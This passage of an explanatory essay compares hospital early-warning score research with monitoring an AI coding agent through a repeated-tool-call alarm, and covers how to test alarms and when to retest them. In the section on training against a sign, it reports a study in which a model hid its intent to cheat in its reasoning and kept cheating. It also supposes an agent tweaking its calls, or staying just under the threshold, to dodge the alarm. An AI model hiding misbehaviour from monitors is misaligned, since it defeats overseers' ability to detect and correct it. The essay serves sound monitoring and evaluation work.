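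At the threshold, the share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest fell by 10.4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 20.1. Data from before the alerts began and from other wards, where staff could not see the scores, showed no clear drop at 65. This is good evidence that the alert and meeting changed what happened, but only for patients near the threshold, and it isn't clear that they were better off. Deaths hardly changed (0.4 points lower, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher), and staff who have just met about a patient may see less need to call the emergency team.

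A larger study of the same index compared 11 New Jersey hospitals before and after they introduced alerts that went straight to emergency teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Those rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the fall was only 18% after adjusting for how ill the patients were. The later patients were apparently less ill, and any difference the adjustment missed would also look like a benefit of the alerts.

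Most of the research on the National Early Warning Score has that weakness. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies of whether using the score improves outcomes. Seventeen compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, with no comparison hospital. Pooling the 11 studies with usable figures on deaths gave 21% lower odds of death, but only the before-and-after studies showed this reduction. The one randomised trial and the studies with a comparison group, one of which covered 13 million patients, showed no difference.

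A before-and-after study could find a benefit that isn't there if it compares different times of year, as many of these studies did. A hospital that adopts the score in July and compares July to December with January to June may credit the score with an improvement caused by the end of the winter flu season. Unfavourable results may also have gone unpublished. When Scott and colleagues left out studies that had appeared only as conference abstracts, the pooled reduction shrank to 9%, and the interval included no effect. They found no evidence of harm, and they note that the score is now so widespread in England that a randomised trial may no longer be possible there. An AI team that switches on an alarm everywhere at once also gives up the chance to run a randomised trial.

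Taken together, randomised trials haven't settled whether acting on a warning helps. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 of them in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under ordinary care, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so these systems could prevent many deaths or cause many. They left the CONCERN trial out of the main comparison because it included intensive care units. They also report a correction to that trial, which changed the reduction in length of stay from 11% to about 4%.

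### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that the alerts called for different responses. The New Jersey alerts went directly to people who could treat the patient, while the Stanford alerts required a meeting. Scott and colleagues found a larger fall in deaths where hospitals introduced the National Early Warning Score together with training or emergency teams. They also cite research showing that staff often don't follow the rules for calling for help.

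CONCERN doesn't fit this explanation well, because its icon interrupted nobody and the rules for responding were the same in both groups. It may instead have passed information to people who lacked it. A sign that reflects a doctor's own suspicion is redundant for that doctor, as with the sepsis alerts that followed antibiotic orders, but it can still inform others. CONCERN reflects nurses' suspicions and displays them to the whole team, including doctors who may not have noticed that a nurse was checking on a patient every hour.

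Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good result. CONCERN had more transfers to intensive care and fewer deaths, while Gallo and colleagues counted a transfer as a bad outcome. Staff decide on transfers, so an alert can change how often they happen without changing how ill anyone is. The coding team would have the same problem if it judged its alarm by how often engineers stop a run, so it should count broken tests instead.

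The trials also differ in how closely people followed the protocol. In a trial of a monitoring display called CoMET, staff moved patients who seemed sicker into the beds that had the display, and Yin and colleagues rated the result at high risk of bias. Other alerts have done well. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial of 15,965 patients in which software read patients' heart tracings and sent warnings to their physicians. The trial met its main goal. None of these studies varied the response while keeping the score the same, so they can't show which part of a package produces the effect.

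### When a successful response makes the alarm look wrong

Once people act on an alarm, its record changes. Suppose the coding team's engineers begin responding to all 650 monthly alarms and prevent half of the 120 failures that the alarm would have preceded. The next month's records look like this:

| | Nobody responds | Half of the early-alarm failures prevented | All of them prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
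| Failures with an early alarm | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Other failures | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 0% |
| PPV | 18% | 9% | 0% |

The alarm is equally good in all three columns. In the last column it is as useful as it could be, but it looks worthless in the records because every prevented failure counts as a false alarm. A team that judged the alarm by these records might switch it off. If the team instead refitted the alarm's threshold to them, it would underestimate how dangerous repeated calls are.

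The distortion can also go the other way, as when a live sepsis alert prompts the orders that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

To keep measuring how well the alarm predicts failure, the team has to leave some alarms unanswered. It should pick them at random, because engineers would skip the alarms that look harmless. Suppose software hides a random fifth of the alarms, or 130 a month, and about 24 of those runs (18%) fail, compared with about 48 (9%) of the 520 runs that get a response. The failures among the hidden alarms show that the sign still predicts failure. The difference of 9 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 16, shows that the response prevents some failures. Any run that the response itself causes to fail counts as a failure in the second group, so the comparison measures the net effect.

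Responding to the hidden alarms would have prevented about 12 of the 24 failures. Each failure costs $1,000, so hiding the alarms costs the team about $12,000 a month and saves $6,500 on reviews, for a net cost of about $5,500. The team may decide to hide fewer alarms once the result is clear.

Nobody should hide an alarm about a failure that could kill someone. A team can instead compare events just above and just below the threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did, or introduce the alarm to groups in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Unlike a hospital, a coding team can also save the state of a run when the alarm goes off, then continue one isolated copy with the response to the alarm and another without it. It would need several copies of each kind because agents vary between attempts, but the failures would not harm users.

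As a further check, the team can count the failures that occur without an alarm. Nobody responded to an alarm in those runs, so a response can't have changed their outcome. If the count rises while the total number of runs stays the same, either failures have become more common or the alarm is missing more of them.

### Training against a sign

A warning sign can also become less reliable when developers try to eliminate it. At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Anyone who tracked only the reasoning would have seen an improvement, even as the reasoning became a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Baker and colleagues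 therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a better score, so the model need not have intended to hide anything. If the penalty depends on the model mentioning cheating, leaving out the mention avoids the penalty just as well as not cheating, and may be easier.

The coding team's alarm could break in this way if the developer of its model penalises repeated tool calls during training. The new model may get stuck less often, or it may learn to change one character in each call so that the arguments are no longer identical and the alarm doesn't count them. The number of alarms falls in both cases, and the team can tell which has happened only from the number of broken tests.

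A sign can also disappear without being disguised. Forbidding Jev to repeat itself on MapReader was worthwhile because it prevented some failures. But the remaining failures involved hardly any repetition, so an alarm based on repetition would have missed nearly all of them. Removing a sign that partly causes failure can be worthwhile, as long as the team stops relying on the alarm afterwards.

Gallo and colleagues used a check that would catch some kinds of evasion. If staff had been adjusting records to avoid alerts, an unusual number of patients would have had scores that peaked just below 65, but the researchers found no such cluster. The coding team can do the same check with the highest repeat count in each run. An unusual number of runs that peak at 4, one short of the alarm, would suggest that the agent has learned to stay under the threshold.

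A team can also keep one measurement out of training and use it only for checking. This works only if nobody uses the measurement to choose between versions of the model, because repeatedly picking the version with the fewest alarms also trains against the alarm, just more slowly.

### What a new model version does to old evidence

When Vasudev and colleagues changed only the agent's model, keeping the critic and the responses the same, the effect on HotPotQA went from none to a 26-point loss. Dubey's monitor was also useless on a second model until it was set up again. Versions from the same developer may differ less than these models did, but the team can't know that without checking.

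Evidence from the old version is still a reason to test the sign on the new one. The definition of failure, the labelling rules, the logging software and the analysis all carry over, so the second test should take much less work than the first. But the threshold, the sensitivity, the lead time, and the rescue and disruption rates are specific to a particular model doing particular work. If the old model repeated actions before it broke something and the new one doesn't, an alarm triggered by repetition won't warn of the new model's failures.

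### Where the hospital comparison breaks down

Hospital research can help the coding team design its study, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the team will find. Training can teach a model to stay below an alarm threshold, whereas a patient's body doesn't learn to keep its pulse below one. No hospital score has had to keep working under those conditions, so we can infer little from decades of experience with vital signs about how long a sign in a model's reasoning will keep predicting failure.

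Patients also deteriorate mostly for separate reasons, so a score that catches 60% of deteriorating patients will usually catch some in any bad week. But thousands of copies of an agent can fail for the same reason on the same day, for instance because an outside service has changed its responses. If that kind of failure is new, an alarm that catches 60% of the agent's past failures may miss every affected run.

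Doctors had good reason to believe that antibiotics help patients with sepsis before anyone built a sepsis alert. Nobody had comparable evidence about undoing an agent's last step, and it turned out to be harmful for MiniMax. An AI team therefore has to test whether the response helps as well as whether the sign predicts failure.

In other ways, the AI team is better off than a hospital. It can rerun a task, restore deleted code and collect thousands of healthy runs in a day. It may also gain more from an alarm, because an agent that works overnight may have nobody watching it. A hospital patient already has nurses who may notice trouble without a score, which limits how much the score can add.

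### When to test again

The coding team should decide what will trigger a new test before it switches the alarm on, because a team that has come to depend on an alarm has little incentive to question it. Its list might look like this:

| What changes | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, even a minor one | The threshold, a month of silent running, and the random test of the response |
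| Any training or prompt aimed at reducing repeated calls | All of the above, with a check for runs that stop just below the threshold |
| New tools, a new log format or a new step limit | The threshold and the lead times |
| A different mix of tasks | The base rate and the comparison with the simple predictor |
| A different response, or different people receiving the alarm | The random test of the response |
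| Fewer than 600 or more than 700 alarms in a month | A review of the logs to find the cause |
| More than 52 failures in a month without any alarm | A review of what the missed failures have in common |
| 15 or fewer failures among the 130 hidden alarms | The test of whether the sign still predicts failure |

The limits in the last three rows come from the team's earlier figures of 650 alarms, 40 failures without an alarm and 24 failures among the hidden alarms. If runs are independent, chance alone would breach each limit in no more than about one month in 20. With three limits, the team can expect a false trigger or two each year, so after a single breach it should check the logs before running a full retest. The team must recalculate the limits if the number of runs changes.

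The team should also repeat the threshold check every few months, even when nothing seems to have changed. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, and users may gradually give the agent harder work. Between checks, the hidden alarms provide a small prospective test every month.
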